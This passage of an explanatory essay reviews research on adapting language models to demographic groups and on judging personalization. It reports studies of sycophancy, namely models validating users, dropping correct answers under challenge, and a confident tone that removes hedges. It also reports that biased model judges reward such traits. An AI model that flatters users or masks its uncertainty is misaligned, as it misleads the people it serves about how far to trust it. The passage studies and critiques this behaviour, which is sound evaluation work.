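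The researchers tested fidelity with survey questions held back from training. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, they checked how often a model favoured a group's answer. They then compared the model adapted to that group with models adapted to other groups.

| Method | Model adapted to this group | Models adapted to other groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 29.1% |
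| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The second column matters because a model could also improve by learning which answers are popular with everybody, which would raise both columns. With DPO, the first column rose by 11.5 points and the second fell slightly, so the models had learned something specific to their own groups. The researchers measured which of several replies had the highest probability under the model, so the result did not depend on a judge.

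Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' manner most, but it was not the most faithful method. It made all 52 of its models less indirect, by more than a point on a five-point scale, while DPO left style nearly unchanged. The training replies were written under instructions to take a side and not hedge. The models' firm tone probably came from those instructions, since it appeared whichever group they were adapted to. A judge that penalises hedging might well reward this tone, but the reward would not reflect adaptation to Democrats, women or people on low incomes.

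Naming the group in the prompt also changed the models' behaviour on several measures, but it hardly improved fidelity. Systems that rely on short user profiles may have the same problem, although a one-line label is a much weaker way to adapt a model than a detailed profile.

Even the faithful models represent a group's most common answer, which some members may not share. A Republican who disagrees with most other Republicans on a question would be worse served by a model perfectly adapted to the group.

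### When adaptation changes how much a model flatters

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether adapting a model to a group makes it more sycophantic. They gave the models 200 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rated how strongly each reply validated the poster. The researchers chose posts that revealed as little as possible about who wrote them, and didn't tell the fine-tuned models which group they had been adapted to. Any change therefore came from the training and would affect whoever used the model.

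With DPO, validation fell in the models adapted to Republicans for all four base models, and rose in those adapted to Democrats for only three of the four. In repeated scoring, the gap between the two groups was 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale for every base model.

Models adapted to Democrats became less likely to accept a post author's account of a dispute, and they abandoned correct answers less often when a user challenged them, so it would be too simple to say that the adaptation made them flatterers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a shift in validation may reflect a moral position the model has learned, for instance about what people owe their families, rather than flattery. In two posts they examined closely, the Democrat-adapted model's responses were both warmer toward the author and more critical of what he had done.

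A single sycophancy score would have hidden most of these changes. Across the 156 models, the average size of the changes was twice their net effect, because increases on some measures cancelled decreases on others. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have looked unchanged on a combined score, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

These shifts can also bias a comparison between groups. If a judge that favours validation rates how well each model suits its group, it will overrate the Democrat-adapted model and underrate the Republican-adapted one, even if both have learned their group's opinions equally well. In this study, DPO improved the match with Democrats by about 6 points more than with Republicans. The judge's bias would have added to that real difference, and nobody could have told from the scores how much of the total was real.

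Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing the survey respondents into random groups and adapting a model to each, a useful control that they didn't run. If those models' validation scores diverged as much as the real groups' did, the divergence would have little to do with politics.

### What if the user likes it?

One could object that much of this worry is misplaced, because personalization is supposed to give people what they want. If a user enjoys long answers or compliments, a model that provides them serves that user well, and it hardly matters that the judge favours them too.

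The objection is mostly right about length. Hong and colleagues note that one user may value the completeness of an answer that another finds bloated, and neither is mistaken. But the objection assumes we know what the user likes, and a judge's score can't establish that if the judge would have liked the long answer anyway. The evidence has to come from the user, who might have asked for detail or repeatedly chosen the longer of two answers.

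It also matters how many people share a preference. If nearly everyone prefers the longer answer, the developer has found a better default, which is useful but doesn't require user profiles. Calling it personalization would give people a reason to hand over personal data needlessly.

Flattery is a harder case because people can enjoy what doesn't help them, as the experiments on human approval showed. A user may still reasonably want encouragement, for example when sharing a first poem. I would give more weight to a preference that the user still holds after learning what the model is doing. I would therefore count a request for gentle feedback more than a thumbs-up for praise, because a user who thought the praise was sincere may not have chosen to be flattered.

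The objection is weakest for confident tone. A person who likes firm answers presumably likes them because they expect them to be right. If steering removes the hedges without changing accuracy, the user gets the tone they wanted but is less able to tell when to trust the answers.

### What a personalization claim should report

The most direct evidence of personalized alignment comes from a blind test with the users themselves. Each user compares the answer adapted to them with a generic answer to the same question and with an answer adapted to a similar user. The generic answer should be a good one from the same model, since a preference for the adapted answer over a careless one is weak evidence of personalization.

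If the adapted answer beats the generic one 60% of the time but beats the answer adapted to another user only 50% of the time, the system has improved its answers in general but hasn't personalized them. If the figures are reversed, it has learned to tell users apart, but they would be equally happy with the generic answer. Only wins in both comparisons support the full claim of personalized alignment. With 100 users who make each comparison once, a win rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a convincing study needs several hundred comparisons of each kind.

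Few studies can ask users about everything, and a model judge can extend the test if the study reports enough to interpret the judge's scores. The study should report those scores when the judge is given the right profile, a closely matched wrong profile, and no profile. It should also report how often the judge agrees with the users on pairs as close as those in the study. The judge's scores will probably be more trustworthy if it can be given the user's explicit wishes instead of a description of the user.

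Evaluations should report changes in length, praise and hedging alongside the fit scores, separately for users who want more of the trait and users who want less. If answers get longer and fit scores rise for both groups, judge bias is a more likely explanation than personalization.

Average quality can also improve while many individual outputs get worse. When Liu and colleagues put five of a user's past records in every prompt, overall quality improved, but 23.2% of the outputs were worse than they would have been with no records. With ten records, 31.7% were worse. A study should therefore report how many users were better off with the generic answer, and whether those users have something in common, such as having said very little about themselves.
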